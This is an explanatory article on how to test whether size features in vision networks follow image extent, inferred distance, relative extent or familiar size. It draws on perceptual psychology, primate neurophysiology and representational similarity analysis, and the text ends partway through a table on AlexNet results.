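# Whether vision models' size representations track image extent or inferred object size

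## Image extent, distance and object size: what a size feature could track

A vision model is a computer program, now almost always a neural network, that takes images as input and produces outputs such as a label, a map of distances, a list of numbers for other programs, or an answer in words. Along the way, the model computes many intermediate values, which researchers can record. A size feature is one of these values, or a combination of them, that rises and falls with how large an object is. "Large" can mean either that the object takes up much of the image or that it is big in the world.

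A 0.5 m object at a distance of 5 m and a 1 m object of the same shape at 10 m both subtend 5.7 degrees at the camera, so their outlines would coincide in a photograph. A feature that follows image extent (how much of the image an object spans) has the same value for both. If the value is higher for the 1 m object, the feature depends on something besides the outline, which could be the object's distance, its surroundings, or the model's recognition of what the object is.

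### The geometry

For an object of size S that faces the camera at distance D, the visual angle α is

α = 2 arctan(S / 2D)

For small angles, this is very nearly S/D in radians, which is 0.1 for both objects here. Textbooks often write tan α = S/D instead, which measures the angle from one end of the object rather than across its middle. The two formulas give almost the same result below about ten degrees.

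A digital camera records pixels, not angles. In the pinhole model, an idealised camera in which all light passes through a single point, similar triangles give the pixel extent h:

h = f × S / D

Here f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, both objects span 100 pixels. D is the depth along the camera's axis, not the distance along the line of sight. A flat object parallel to the image plane therefore keeps the same pixel extent as it moves towards the edge of the frame at constant depth, although its visual angle shrinks slightly.

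Taking logarithms turns the relation into a sum:

log h = log f + log S − log D

For a given camera, only two of the three quantities (extent, distance, object size) can vary freely. This constraint causes most of the difficulty in determining what a size feature tracks. If an experimenter changes an object's size at a fixed distance, extent and object size rise together, so the experiment can't show which one the feature tracks. If the experimenter instead moves one object back and forth, log extent falls by as much as log distance rises. Enlarging the object as it recedes, to keep its extent constant, makes object size proportional to distance.

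Image extent h correlates with object size S even when the images show every size at every distance D. If log S and log D vary independently and equally widely, log h correlates with log S at 1/√2, or about 0.71. A feature that tracks only image extent will therefore look like a fairly good object-size feature on a scatter plot. Regressing the feature on all three logarithms doesn't help, because with a fixed camera that regression has no unique solution.

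Converting pixel extent to visual angle requires the camera's focal length, since α = 2 arctan(h / 2f), where h is the extent and f the focal length, both in pixels. An outline of 100 pixels subtends 5.7 degrees at f = 1,000 but 2.9 degrees at f = 2,000. A 0.5 m object at 10 m, photographed at f = 2,000, therefore fills the same 100 pixels as the two objects above. An error in the assumed focal length causes a proportional error in any distance computed from pixel extent and a known object size. Shrinking a photograph to half its width halves both h and f, so the angle can still be recovered if the resizing is known. Cropping changes neither h nor f, but it changes the fraction of the picture that the object fills.

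### Size constancy, Emmert's law and the invariance hypothesis

Psychologists have studied the same ambiguity in people for well over a century. As a train leaves the platform, its image on the retina halves each time its distance doubles, yet people watching see it moving away, not shrinking. Sperandio and Chouinard, in *The mechanisms of size constancy*, use this example to introduce size constancy, which means judging an object as equally large although its image extent changes with distance. The constancy isn't quite complete. Hatfield (2014), in *Psychological Experiments and Phenomenal Experience in Size and Shape Constancy*, observes that distant things usually look somewhat smaller, even though people recognise at once that nothing has shrunk.

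In the classic measurement, by Holway and Boring (1941), observers looked down a long corridor at discs 10 to 120 feet away. Every disc subtended 1 degree, so the far ones were physically much larger. For each disc, observers adjusted a circle of light, 10 feet away in an intersecting corridor, until the two looked equal in size. An observer who matched visual angle would set the circle to about 2 inches for every disc. An observer with perfect constancy would match physical size, from about 2 inches for the nearest disc to about 25 for the farthest. With full distance information, the settings were close to constancy, whether observers used one eye or two. As a peephole and then further restrictions removed that information, the settings moved towards a visual-angle match. Holway and Boring concluded that size constancy is a limiting case rather than a general rule. Because responses can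 fall anywhere between the two extremes, researchers often report a constancy index, which is 0 when a response follows image extent and 1 when it follows object size.

Afterimages help to show which distance matters. Someone who stares at a bright light and then looks at a wall will see a patch on the wall. The patch has a fixed visual angle, but it looks larger on a wall that is farther away. Emmert described the effect in 1881, and the modern form of Emmert's law is

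s = d × tan α

where s is the perceived size and d is inferred distance, the distance that the observer's visual system assigns to the surface. Hershenson's textbook chapter *Empiricist View* describes a demonstration by Ames, who kept a card at a fixed distance and used occlusion (one thing covering part of another) to make it look nearer or farther than it was. The afterimage on the card shrank or grew to match, although the card had not moved.

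The size-distance invariance hypothesis looks almost identical but is weaker. It fixes only a ratio:

s / d = tan α

An observer who sees an outline of 5.7 degrees may perceive a 0.5 m object at 5 m, a 1 m object at 10 m or a 2 m object at 20 m. All three satisfy the invariance hypothesis, so other information must determine which one the observer perceives. The hypothesis relates perceived size to perceived distance, whereas Emmert's law gives a size from information about distance.

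*A Binocular Information Source for Size Perception* (2017) calls attempts to validate that relation inconclusive at best. It gives the example of an experiment that Heinemann and colleagues published in 1959. When observers' eyes turned inward more strongly, as they do for near objects, a target looked smaller, as the hypothesis requires. But the observers also reported that it looked farther away, when the hypothesis requires it to look nearer. Researchers call such results the size-distance paradox. *Empiricist View* describes a proposed solution, which it admits is controversial, that distinguishes the distance a visual system registers and uses for size from the distance a person reports. Similarly, the distance a vision model outputs may differ from the distance that scales its size features, if any does.

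People can also judge angular size when asked to. *Empiricist View* reports a 1955 experiment in which Gilinsky placed triangles 42 to 78 inches in size in the open, between 100 and 4,000 feet away. When observers were asked to match each triangle's real size, their matches were slightly too large over the whole range. When they were asked to imagine a picture and match the piece that the same triangle would cut out of it, their matches moved closer to visual angle. Angular judgements are also biased. Higashiyama suggests in *Apparent Linear Size and Angular Size* that people perceive an angle of about 5 degrees as roughly twice as large as it is. Since people can judge both kinds of size, a network could likewise represent both at once, and finding a feature for image extent does not rule out another for object size in the same layer.

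Human results need some care as a benchmark for models. A person looking at a picture gets conflicting signals, because perspective and shading suggest depth while the focus and convergence of the eyes indicate a flat surface. Sperandio and Chouinard mention this conflict as a possible reason why depth in pictures changes perceived size less than real distance does. A model given a single photograph has only the pictorial cues, without focus or convergence to contradict them.

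### Four things a size feature could follow

The simplest candidate is image extent. A model can compute it from the object's outline alone, and a model that doesn't need physical size may have no other size feature.

A second candidate is distance-scaled extent. The model infers a distance d and combines it with the extent, as in Emmert's law, to get something proportional to h × d / f. Errors in d should carry over to the feature, so if the model places the 1 m object at 8 m instead of 10 m, the feature should have the value for a 0.8 m object. The feature may also be correct only up to a common scale factor for the whole scene, since most distance cues indicate which of two things is farther, not how many metres away either one is. Distance must also be measured from some point. Wagemans, van Doorn and Koenderink (2011), in *Pictorial depth probed through relative sizes*, argue that "distance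 from the eye" is meaningless inside a picture, because the eye is not in the pictured space. For a photograph or a computer-rendered scene, the camera position can stand in for the eye, but a freehand drawing may have no such point.

A size feature could also track relative extent, the object's extent compared with that of its surroundings. On a floor of 0.25 m tiles, with f still at 1,000, the front edge of a tile is 50 pixels wide at 5 m and 25 pixels wide at 10 m. The 0.5 m object therefore covers two tile widths where it stands and the 1 m object covers four, a comparison that requires no estimate of distance.

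The horizon gives a similar ratio for height. For a level camera at height E above flat ground, the foot of an object at distance D appears f × E / D pixels below the horizon, and an object of height S spans f × S / D pixels. Dividing the second by the first cancels the distance and the focal length, leaving S/E. With the camera 1.6 m up, the foot of the 0.5 m object is 320 pixels below the horizon and that of the 1 m object is 160 pixels below it, so the ratios are 0.31 and 0.63, which are the two heights in units of camera height. *J. J. Gibson's "Ground Theory of Space Perception"* expresses the same relation by saying that the part of a grounded object below the horizon equals the height of the eye.

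Whether people rely on this ratio is less certain. Kim and Harris (2026), in *The influence of eye level and the horizon on the perception of size and distance*, had participants match an object in a projected corridor scene to a real object in their hands. When participants adjusted the object's position, the result agreed with its image extent, but when they adjusted its extent, they consistently made it too large. Kim and Harris expressed the data as horizon ratios and suggested that people might use the ratio for such tasks. *A Binocular Information Source for Size Perception* cites work by Wraga in which the ratio helped people judge heights but barely helped with widths. Whether or not people use the ratio, a model feature that follows relative extent will show size constancy without any estimate of distance, so constancy alone doesn't prove that a model estimates distance.

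The last candidate is familiar size, the usual size of objects in a recognised category. *Empiricist View* describes the standard demonstration, in which an experimenter enlarges a photograph of a playing card and places it in a dark room, far enough away that it subtends the same angle as a normal card nearer by. Viewers report a normal card at the nearer distance. A model feature that tracked familiar size would have a high value for elephants and a low one for mice, whatever their outlines and wherever they stood. Sperandio and Chouinard use an elephant as an example of size constancy, but the example is awkward because recognition alone would make an elephant seem large both near and far. Gogel found that familiar size changed the distances people reported in words but not the distances he inferred from their responses when they moved their heads. He concluded that familiarity had affected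 their reasoning but not their perception.

Each pair of candidates comes apart under some manipulation:

| Pair | Manipulation | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Image extent, distance-scaled extent | Keep the object's pixels and change the cues to its distance | Only distance-scaled extent changes |
| Image extent, relative extent | Keep the object's pixels and change the floor tiles or the horizon | Only relative extent changes |
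| Image extent, familiar size | Show a mouse and an elephant at the same pixel extent | Only familiar size differs |
| Distance-scaled extent, relative extent | Raise the camera; keep the object's size and distance | Only the horizon ratio changes |
| Distance-scaled extent, familiar size | Render a car the size of a shoe, with good distance cues | Distance-scaled extent matches a shoe, familiar size a car |
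| Relative extent, familiar size | Keep the object's pixels and halve the width of the tiles | Relative extent doubles, familiar size stays |

The fourth row is the hardest because tiles and horizons are also cues to distance, and a model may infer distance from how low in the picture an object stands. Raising the camera could therefore also change the inferred distance, and the experimenter has to check whether it did.

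Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, give a toy version of the underlying trap. Someone looks for a brain response to the ripeness of apples, and uses a variety in which the red ones tend to be ripe and the green ones are not. A response to colour will pass for a response to ripeness. Their remedy is to measure what a response r tells about the property of interest s once another property n is held fixed:

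conditional sensitivity = I(s; r | n) / H(s | n)

H is the uncertainty about s that remains when n is known, and I is how much of that uncertainty r removes. Here s is object size and n is image extent. When extent is fixed, a feature that tracks only extent does not change, so it scores 0. But a feature that tracks only distance scores as well as one that tracks object size, because distance determines object size when extent is fixed. Telling the two apart requires a second comparison, in which one object of constant size moves nearer and farther. This tests what Pohl and colleagues call invariance, which means that, given s, the response should not depend on n, which is distance in this comparison.

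### Layers, features and linear probes

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each made up of units. In the simplest design, a unit computes a weighted sum of values from the previous layer and applies a simple nonlinear function to it, such as replacing negative results with zero. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce errors in the final output on a large set of examples. A unit's value for a particular image is its activation, and the activations of a whole layer form a vector. A layer of 1,000 units therefore represents each image as a point in a 1,000-dimensional space.

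A feature may be one unit or a direction in that space, meaning a fixed weighted sum of many activations. Directions matter because a network can spread a property over many units. Image networks often repeat the same units at many positions in the picture, so an experimenter has to choose where to read them. An average over all positions can grow with image extent simply because a larger outline covers more of them.

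A linear probe searches for a direction that predicts a property. The experimenter collects images for which the property, such as distance, is known and records the activation vector a for each. The experimenter then fits weights w and a constant b so that w · a + b comes as close as possible to the known values, leaving the network unchanged. The probe's accuracy on new images measures how well the property can be read linearly from the layer. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) use the eye to explain why researchers keep probes simple. The signals that leave the retina contain information about what an object is, but only a complicated decoder could extract it. Linear readability roughly indicates what the next stage of processing could pick up in one step.

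A linear probe for log object size can succeed even if nothing in the network combines extent and distance. Suppose the camera is fixed and a layer holds log extent along one direction and log distance along another. By the logarithmic formula above, the probe can get log object size by adding the two.

Information that a state carries differs from information that a model uses. A state carries information about size if its value depends statistically on size across some set of images, a weak condition that even raw pixels meet. A model uses a state as information about size if changing the state while keeping the image fixed shifts later activity or the output as it would for a larger or smaller object. As Baker and colleagues stress, linear decoding cannot establish that a model uses information, because the information may be easy to read out and still play no part in what the system does.

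Intervening on a representation can give strong evidence that a system uses it. Pohl and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment in which Salzman and colleagues electrically stimulated neurons in a motion area of monkeys' brains. The monkeys' reports of motion shifted towards the direction to which those neurons responded most strongly. Recording the neurons alone could not have ruled out that the stimulus affected both the neurons and the reports, without the neurons affecting the reports.

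## Measuring how one feature responds to image extent and to distance

Before intervening on a size feature, an experimenter needs to know what the feature responds to. The direct way to find out is to vary image extent and distance independently and record the feature's activation each time. In a computer-rendered scene, the experimenter can put an object at any distance and rescale it to span the desired number of pixels.

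### The regression and the constancy index

The experimenter chooses several extents h and several distances D, renders every combination of the two, and records the feature's activation a for each image. The next step is to fit

a = b0 + b1 ln h + b2 ln D

The slope b1 is the effect of extent at a fixed distance, and b2 is the effect of distance at a fixed extent. If the feature follows image extent, b2 is 0. Suppose instead that the activation rises by k for each unit of log object size. Since ln S = ln h + ln D − ln f, the activation is

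a = k ln h + k ln D + constant

and the two slopes are equal. The ratio b2/b1 is therefore a constancy index, with a value of 0 for a feature that follows image extent and 1 for a feature that follows object size.

The table gives invented activations for four images, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and the object's physical size in brackets:

| Extent | Distance 5 m | Distance 10 m |
|---|---|---|
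| 50 pixels | 1.0 (0.25 m) | 2.5 (0.5 m) |
| 100 pixels | 3.1 (0.5 m) | 4.4 (1 m) |

Doubling the extent raises the activation by 2.1 at 5 m and by 1.9 at 10 m, an average of 2.0. Doubling the distance raises it by 1.5 and 1.3, an average of 1.4. Dividing both averages by ln 2 gives b1 = 2.89 and b2 = 2.02, so the index is 0.70. The shortfall from perfect constancy can also be seen directly in the two 0.5 m objects, since the nearer one gives 3.1 and the farther one 2.5, when perfect constancy would make them equal.

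The index also determines how much the extent must change to offset a change in distance. If the distance doubles, the experimenter would have to shrink the extent by a factor of 2^0.7, or about 1.6, to keep this feature's activation unchanged. With an index of 1, the factor would be 2, and with an index of 0, the extent would not need to change.

The activation doesn't have to be linear in the logarithms. If a = F(ln h + c ln D) for some smoothly rising function F, the local slope is F′ for log extent and c × F′ for log distance, so their ratio is c for any such F. A straight-line fit over a wide range can still be poor, so it helps to check that different parts of the grid give similar ratios.

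Extent has to be measured in the image the network receives. *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (2019) applies the pinhole relation to network inputs and points out that resizing during pre-processing changes the distribution of object extents. Resizing every image by the same factor adds a constant to ln h and so changes only b0. Cropping each image around its object and enlarging the crop to a standard size would be worse, because it would remove most of the variation in extent.

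Other properties of the picture can be mistaken for distance. An object farther away on a floor also appears higher in the picture, so a unit that responds to position will have a non-zero b2. The experimenter can prevent this by shifting the view so that the object appears at the same place in every image. Floor tiles are harder to control for, because a feature that tracks the object's extent relative to the tiles will also have an index of 1. The experimenter can detect such a feature only by changing the tiles separately.

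The ratio is unstable when b1 is close to 0, and it is meaningless for a feature that responds only to distance. The results should therefore include both slopes as well as the ratio and its uncertainty.

A single unit with an index near 1 is weak evidence in a layer of thousands. If every unit adds log extent and log distance, with random weights drawn from the same normal distribution centred on zero, about 6% of the units will have an index between 0.8 and 1.2. Those units do vary with object size, but only because their two weights happen to be nearly equal. Finding clearly more than 6% of units in that range would be stronger evidence.

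### Features with a preferred size

Many neurons respond most strongly to one size and less to smaller or larger ones, so a straight line fits their responses badly. If the tested extents lie evenly on both sides of the peak, b1 can be 0 even for a feature that is highly sensitive to size.

For these features the experimenter measures a whole tuning curve, activation against extent, at each distance, and finds the preferred extent h* at the peak. If the feature follows image extent, h* is the same at every distance. If the feature prefers a particular object size S*, the pinhole relation gives

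h* = f × S* / D

A feature that prefers 1 m objects therefore peaks at 200 pixels when the object is 5 m away, at 100 pixels at 10 m and at 50 pixels at 20 m. On logarithmic axes, the preferred extent falls with distance along a line with a slope of −1. Intermediate cases follow ln h* = constant − c ln D, where c is the same constancy index as before.

Distance can also change the height of a tuning curve without moving its peak, which neuroscientists call a gain change. An experimenter who tested only small extents, where the curve is still rising, could mistake this for size constancy, because activation would increase with both extent and distance in either case. Testing extents beyond the peak distinguishes the two. There, moving the object away at a constant extent lowers the activation of a feature tuned to object size, because the object must be physically larger, but raises the activation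 if distance only increases the gain.

### When the model's distances are wrong

Everything so far has used the true distance, which the experimenter knows from the rendering program. The model has only its inferred distance d. Suppose that d grows as a power of the true distance, d = k × D^g, and that a feature follows inferred size perfectly. Its activation is then a constant plus a multiple of

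ln h + ln d = ln h + g ln D + ln k

and the index is g. The invented feature above, with its index of 0.70, could therefore be a flawless readout of inferred size in a model for which g is 0.7. If such a model is right about objects at 5 m, it places objects that are really 10 m away at 8.1 m. The same index would result if the model's distances were accurate and the feature corrected for only part of them. In general, the index against true distance is c × g, where c is the index against inferred distance.

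g is probably below 1 in people too. Qian and Yazdanbakhsh (2015), in *A Neural Model of Distance-Dependent Percept of Object Size Constancy*, note that people tend to overestimate short viewing distances and underestimate long ones, even within arm's reach. Underestimating every distance by the same percentage would change only k.

The remedy is to replace ln D in the regression with ln d, where d comes from the model's own depth output at the object or from a linear probe for distance. A perfect feature for inferred size then scores 1 for any value of g. The readout has to be a distance, but an error of a constant factor doesn't affect the result. Some depth networks output inverse depth, which reverses the sign of b2, and an unknown constant added to the inverse depth also distorts the index.

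This correction assumes that the readout matches the distance that scales the feature. As with the distances that people report, it may not.

Noise in the readout also affects the index. If random error makes up a fifth of the variance in the readout's logarithm, and extent varies independently of the readout, b2 shrinks by a fifth and a perfect feature scores 0.8. The experimenter can correct for this by estimating g from a separate regression of ln d on ln D and dividing the original index by g.

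That shortcut fails if the model uses small extent as a cue to distance. Suppose the model's distance readout is d = k × D^g × h^(−e). A perfect feature for inferred size then has an index of g / (1 − e) against true distance. With g = 0.7 and e = 0.3, the index is exactly 1, although the model's distances are wrong. Regressing on the readout still works if other cues also affect it. If the readout depends on extent alone, ln d is a linear function of ln h, and the regression cannot separate their effects.

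### Size tuning in monkey V4

Shingo Tanaka and Ichiro Fujita published the tuning-shift experiment in 2015. They recorded from single neurons in macaque monkeys' V4, a middle stage of the visual pathway that deals with objects. The monkeys saw random-dot stereograms, which present a separate dot pattern to each eye. A small horizontal offset between the two eyes' images of a patch, called its binocular disparity, makes the patch appear nearer or farther than its surroundings. As Neuronline's *Why Is the Size of an Object Unchanged* explains, this method changes the patch's apparent distance without changing any cue that a single eye could pick up, so perspective, tiles and height in the picture can't account for the results.

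Most of the neurons preferred larger images when the patch appeared near and smaller ones when it appeared far, as they would if they preferred a particular object size. Osaka University's *Why is an object's size perceived the same* (2015) announced that these neurons calculate an object's size from its image size and distance. This is a strong reading, because any shift in the right direction makes the constancy index positive, but an index of 1 requires the preferred extent to halve each time the distance doubles.

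Tanaka and Fujita also varied the vergence angle, the angle between the two eyes' lines of sight, which indicates how far away the eyes are fixating. This did not affect the shift, according to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Neural Mechanism of Size Constancy Clarified*. But the same disparity corresponds to different changes in distance depending on where the eyes are fixating. Linton (2021), in *Does Vergence Affect Perceived Size?*, gives the example of a 1-degree change in disparity, which could correspond to a move from 20 to 21 cm or from 2 to 4 m. To track object size, a neuron's preferred extent should shrink by about 5% in the first case and by half in the second, so a neuron whose shift doesn't depend on vergence can't shift correctly in both. Tanaka and Fujita suggest that different neurons handle different fixation distances, and they built a simple circuit model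 that reproduces the shift without any information about fixation. If they are right, V4 represents object size across a population of neurons, and no single neuron would have an index of 1 at every distance.

Dobbins and colleagues had earlier found the gain pattern instead. According to Qian and Yazdanbakhsh, many cells in V1, V2 and V4 kept the same preferred retinal size (image extent at the eye) at all viewing distances, but their firing rates changed. Some fired more to near stimuli and others to far ones, and only a few were unaffected by distance.

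Qian and Yazdanbakhsh built a model to show how such cells could contribute to size constancy. It multiplies the response of each of 40 disparity-tuned cells by that of each of 5 vergence-tuned cells. A weighted sum of the 200 products gives a perceived distance, which then scales the activity of size-tuned cells. Scaling alone did not shift the peaks of the tuning curves. To make activity spread further across V1 for distant objects, they had to add interactions between neighbouring size-tuned cells. The model shows that such a circuit is possible, but several of its connections were untested predictions when Qian and Yazdanbakhsh published it.

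### Apparent distance and the map in V1

V1, the primary visual cortex, contains a map of the retina. An object with a larger retinal size activates a larger patch of this map. Experimenters can measure the patch with functional MRI (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. If they hold retinal size constant and change only the apparent distance, any resulting change in the patch corresponds to b2 in the regression.

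Yeh, Gayet and colleagues (2025), in *The neural time course of size constancy in natural scenes*, cite four such studies from 2006 to 2015. All used variants of the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make one of two identical objects look farther away and therefore larger. The object that looked larger activated a larger part of V1. Linton (2021), in *V1 as an egocentric cognitive map*, says the change in V1 was about 20% in one experiment, almost exactly the change in angular size that observers perceived. The index this implies depends on the pictured distances. If the far object appeared twice as far away as the near one, a 20% increase would correspond to an index of ln 1.2 / ln 2, or 0.26.

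Xia, Wang and Chen (2017), in *Neural Correlates underlying Size Constancy in Virtual Three-Dimensional Space*, describe a similar experiment by Sperandio and colleagues that used real distances. Observers in the scanner looked at an afterimage on screens at different distances, and V1 activity changed with the afterimage's perceived size although the image on the retina stayed the same. In another experiment that Linton discusses, people had nearly perfect size constancy under real viewing conditions, but the recorded neural activity could account for only half of it.

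Xia and colleagues themselves got a result that seems to point the other way. Participants wearing 3D goggles saw the same object near or far. In a control condition, other participants saw a large and a small flat object whose retinal sizes matched those of the near and far objects. In both conditions, larger retinal images produced more activity in overlapping regions, which included the calcarine cortex, where V1 lies. The participants had probably perceived the 3D objects as equal in size. When nine other people adjusted the far object to look the same as the near one, they set it to 7.77 degrees on average; the correct value was 7.67.

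This overlap doesn't rule out a distance effect in V1. From near to far, extent falls as distance rises, so for equal logarithmic steps the response changes in proportion to b2 − b1 in the 3D condition and to −b1 in the flat condition. If the index is below 1, both changes go in the same direction. An effect of distance would show up as a difference between the two changes, which an overlap analysis doesn't measure. Xia and colleagues did find that part of the occipital cortex was more strongly coupled with temporal and frontal areas in the 3D condition, and with parietal areas in the flat one.

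### Perception, feedback or judgement

How V1 could contain information about apparent distance is disputed. *Behavioral examination of the role of the primary visual cortex* suggests that feedback from higher visual areas is a major source, since the brain probably analyzes depth in a scene beyond V1. The fMRI results can't settle this because, as *Difference thresholds in 3D space depend on perceived size, not depth* points out, the fMRI signal is much slower than neural activity, so it mixes V1's first response with later feedback.

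Yeh and colleagues used electroencephalography (EEG), a fast measure of electrical activity at the scalp. They placed objects with a large or small retinal size at near or far positions in photographs of outdoor scenes, and degraded the objects to make them hard to recognise, which limited the influence of familiar size. One experiment had 36 participants and another had 31. The researchers used classifiers to distinguish large from small retinal sizes based on the EEG, in two comparisons. One was between large near objects and small far ones, which look fairly similar in size. The other was between large far objects and small near ones, which look very different in size.

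The design is a two-by-two version of the regression. In the invented table, the corresponding differences are 3.1 − 2.5 = 0.6 and 4.4 − 1.0 = 3.4. Dividing their difference by their sum gives 2.8 / 4.0 = 0.70, which is again the constancy index. The EEG results give no index because classifier accuracy doesn't grow in proportion to such differences. They do show when distance begins to have an effect. The classifiers could detect retinal size from 80 ms after the scene appeared. Distance affected their performance from 200 ms when participants looked directly at the objects, and from 280 ms when the objects were off to the side.

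A delay of 120 ms or more fits the feedback account. Some earlier studies found faster effects, including one within 100 ms in monkey V1 and one at about 50 ms in human EEG. But Yeh and colleagues observe that in all of those studies, the distance cues were visible before the object appeared. The brain could therefore have prepared a correction in advance. The scalp recordings don't isolate V1, so the source of the late effect remains uncertain.

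Linton goes further and argues that size and distance are automatic inferences about what a person sees, not part of the visual experience itself, and that V1 hosts some of those inferences. Linton compares them with reading, where someone who can read and someone who can't have the same visual experience of a page, but only the reader understands the words. If Linton is right, a V1 response that matches reported size would not prove that the object looks larger.

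Linton's own experiment tested whether vergence affects perceived size. Eleven observers, including Linton, watched a target in darkness for five seconds while the separation between the two eyes' images gradually changed its vergence distance from 50 to 25 cm. The target also grew or shrank by up to 20% during that time, and observers had to say which. With full size constancy, the target would have had to double in size to look unchanged. The experiment was designed to detect biases as small as 1.5%, and Linton found no evidence that vergence had any effect on perceived size.

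The result contrasts sharply with work on afterimages. Linton estimates from another group's data that one observer's afterimage grew from 3.3 cm to 6.3 cm as the vergence distance increased from 25 to 50 cm, an index of 0.93. Linton suspects that observers in such experiments could tell from other cues, such as the movement of their own hands, that the distance had changed. But the null result could also have occurred because the slow change in vergence never altered the distance that observers inferred. In that case, perceived size would have stayed the same even if the visual system scales size perfectly by inferred distance.

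Ho and Schwarzkopf (2022), in *The human primary visual cortex (V1) encodes the perceived position*, found that V1 responses matched the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads change the apparent length of a line. The responses did not match the curveball effect, in which a moving object appears to leave its true path. V1 therefore doesn't always reflect where things appear to be, and we can't assume from one illusion that it generally tracks perceived size.

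### Why constancy is weaker in pictures

In the studies Linton reviews, size constancy in pictures is only 10 to 45% of what people experience in real scenes. The usual explanation is that pictures have only cues such as perspective and familiar size, while real scenes also provide vergence, focus, binocular disparity and motion parallax (the way nearer things shift more as the viewer moves).

Linton believes that part of the gap comes from comparing answers to different questions. In one experiment, observers looking at a picture of two balls judged the farther ball to take up 17% more of the picture than the nearer one, although both covered the same angle. People also judge the farther ball in such a picture to be many times larger physically. The figures for pictures usually describe how much of the picture an object seems to take up, while the near-perfect constancy of Emmert's law describes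 how large it seems physically. Some of the gap would therefore disappear if experimenters asked about physical size in both settings.

The same ambiguity affects comparisons with models. Human results with pictures are the fairer standard for a network that receives single photographs. But an index of 0.2 in one of its features would be close to the index for people's judgements of how much of the picture an object fills, and far below the index for their judgements of how big the object is.

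### Single units in artificial networks

Few studies, if any, have run the extent-by-distance test on single units of artificial networks or on sparse features, which are directions that a second network extracts from a model's activity so that only a few are active for any one image. The nearest work varies extent alone. *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex* (2016) compared neurons in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of object vision, with units in AlexNet, an early image-classification network. The tuning curves of many AlexNet units kept a similar shape when the stimuli changed scale. Only a small minority of units had a clear preferred size, and even fewer kept that preference across several shapes. Most units would therefore have no peak for an experimenter to track, so the regression is the more suitable test.

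In *Coding of relative size in monkey inferotemporal cortex*, Vighneshvel and Arun (2015) measured responses to relative size by showing monkeys two-part shapes, with each part at one of two sizes. The neurons responded similarly to all four versions, but their tuning was more consistent between versions in which both parts changed size together. In some cells, interactions between the parts made the responses to these versions similar. These cells could help with size constancy by comparing an object with its neighbours.

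*Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks* (2024) turns this into an index for artificial networks:

RS = (d2 − d1) / (d2 + d1)

Here d1 is the change in a network's activity when the parts change size disproportionately, and d2 is the change when they keep their proportions. A network sensitive to relative size gets a negative score, because proportional changes affect it less. The index doesn't involve distance, so a strongly negative score is compatible with any value of b2/b1.

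## Comparing whole layers with object size, image extent and depth

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures whether pairs of images that differ more in some property, such as object size, also differ more in the activity they produce across a whole layer. It can use ordinary photographs, whereas the extent-by-distance regression tests one feature at a time and needs images in which the experimenter controls both extent and distance. Much of the evidence about object size in image-recognition networks comes from RSA.

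### From activations to a partial correlation

The experimenter runs n images through the network and records the layer's activation vector x for each one. The dissimilarity of images i and j is usually one minus the Pearson correlation ρ between their vectors:

d_ij = 1 − ρ(x_i, x_j)

These numbers form a dissimilarity matrix. It is symmetric, so only the n(n − 1)/2 entries above the diagonal are needed (6 for four images, 19,900 for 200). The experimenter then builds a second matrix from the property, for instance from the absolute difference in log object size between each pair of images, and correlates the two lists of entries. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) defines its RSA score this way. Other studies correlate ranks instead, so the relation need not be linear.

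Suppose that a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels photographs a 0.25 m bucket and a 0.5 m suitcase, both 5 m away, a 1 m table at 10 m and a 4 m car at 20 m. Their extents are 50, 100, 100 and 200 pixels. The table gives invented dissimilarities for a layer, with the differences in size, extent and distance counted in doublings:

| Pair | Layer | Object size | Image extent | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
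| Bucket, suitcase | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bucket, table | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bucket, car | 0.7 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Suitcase, table | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suitcase, car | 0.4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Table, car | 0.3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The layer's column correlates with object size at 0.77, which looks impressive. But it correlates with extent at 0.95, and size and extent correlate with each other at 0.81. Partial correlation removes the part of the size effect that extent can account for. With L for the layer, S for size and h for extent,

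r(L, S | h) = (r_LS − r_Lh × r_Sh) / √((1 − r_Lh²)(1 − r_Sh²))

This layer follows image extent. The numerator of its partial correlation with object size, controlling for extent, is 0.77 − 0.95 × 0.81, which is 0 to two decimal places. Its partial correlation with extent, controlling for size, is 0.87.

Depth cannot also be controlled for with these four objects, because the depth entry in every row is the size entry minus the extent entry, so any two of the columns determine the third. This happens whenever the physically larger object of each pair is at least as large as the other in the image.

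RSA also misses some size information that the regression would detect, so a weak RSA result is poor evidence that a layer has no size feature. If a larger outline multiplied every activation by the same factor, the activations for the large and small versions would have a Pearson correlation of 1 and therefore a dissimilarity of 0. The layer's matrix also reflects everything the layer responds to, so one perfect object-size feature among thousands of others may barely change the matrix's correlation with object size.

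### An object-size axis in recognition networks

In *Real-world size of objects serves as an axis of object space*, Huang, Song and Liu (2022) looked for sensitivity to object size mainly in AlexNet, an early image-classification network. They showed it images of 100 objects without backgrounds, from a thumbtack to the Colosseum, and sorted the objects into eight ranks by physical size. They averaged each layer's responses within each rank, then compared the similarities between ranks with those of an ideal observer, whose similarities fall steadily as ranks move apart. The correlation was 0.96 in the fourth convolutional layer, and every convolutional layer except the first showed some sensitivity to size.

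Averaging produces much of the 0.96 figure by largely cancelling out whatever distinguishes objects of the same rank, so the figure doesn't show that the layer encodes little besides size. The results for individual objects are more modest. Huang and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activity varies most, to the layer's responses to 50,000 photographs. The second component, PC2, rose with the logarithm of object size and shared 48% of its variance with it. When they removed PC2 from the responses, the match with the ideal observer fell from 0.96 to about 0.54, calculated from the drop they reported. Removing any of the other 49 components they kept had almost no effect.

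They then looked for the source of this axis by changing one thing at a time:

| Manipulation | Match with the ideal observer |
|---|---|
| Original network | 0.96 |
| Training images with everything outside the object's bounding box blanked | 0.96 |
| Training to separate only living things from artefacts | 0.95 |
| Training to separate 19 broad categories | 0.96 |
| Test images reduced to silhouettes | 0.89 |
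| Test images reduced to texture | 0.73 |
| Training images repainted in random artistic styles | 0.86 |

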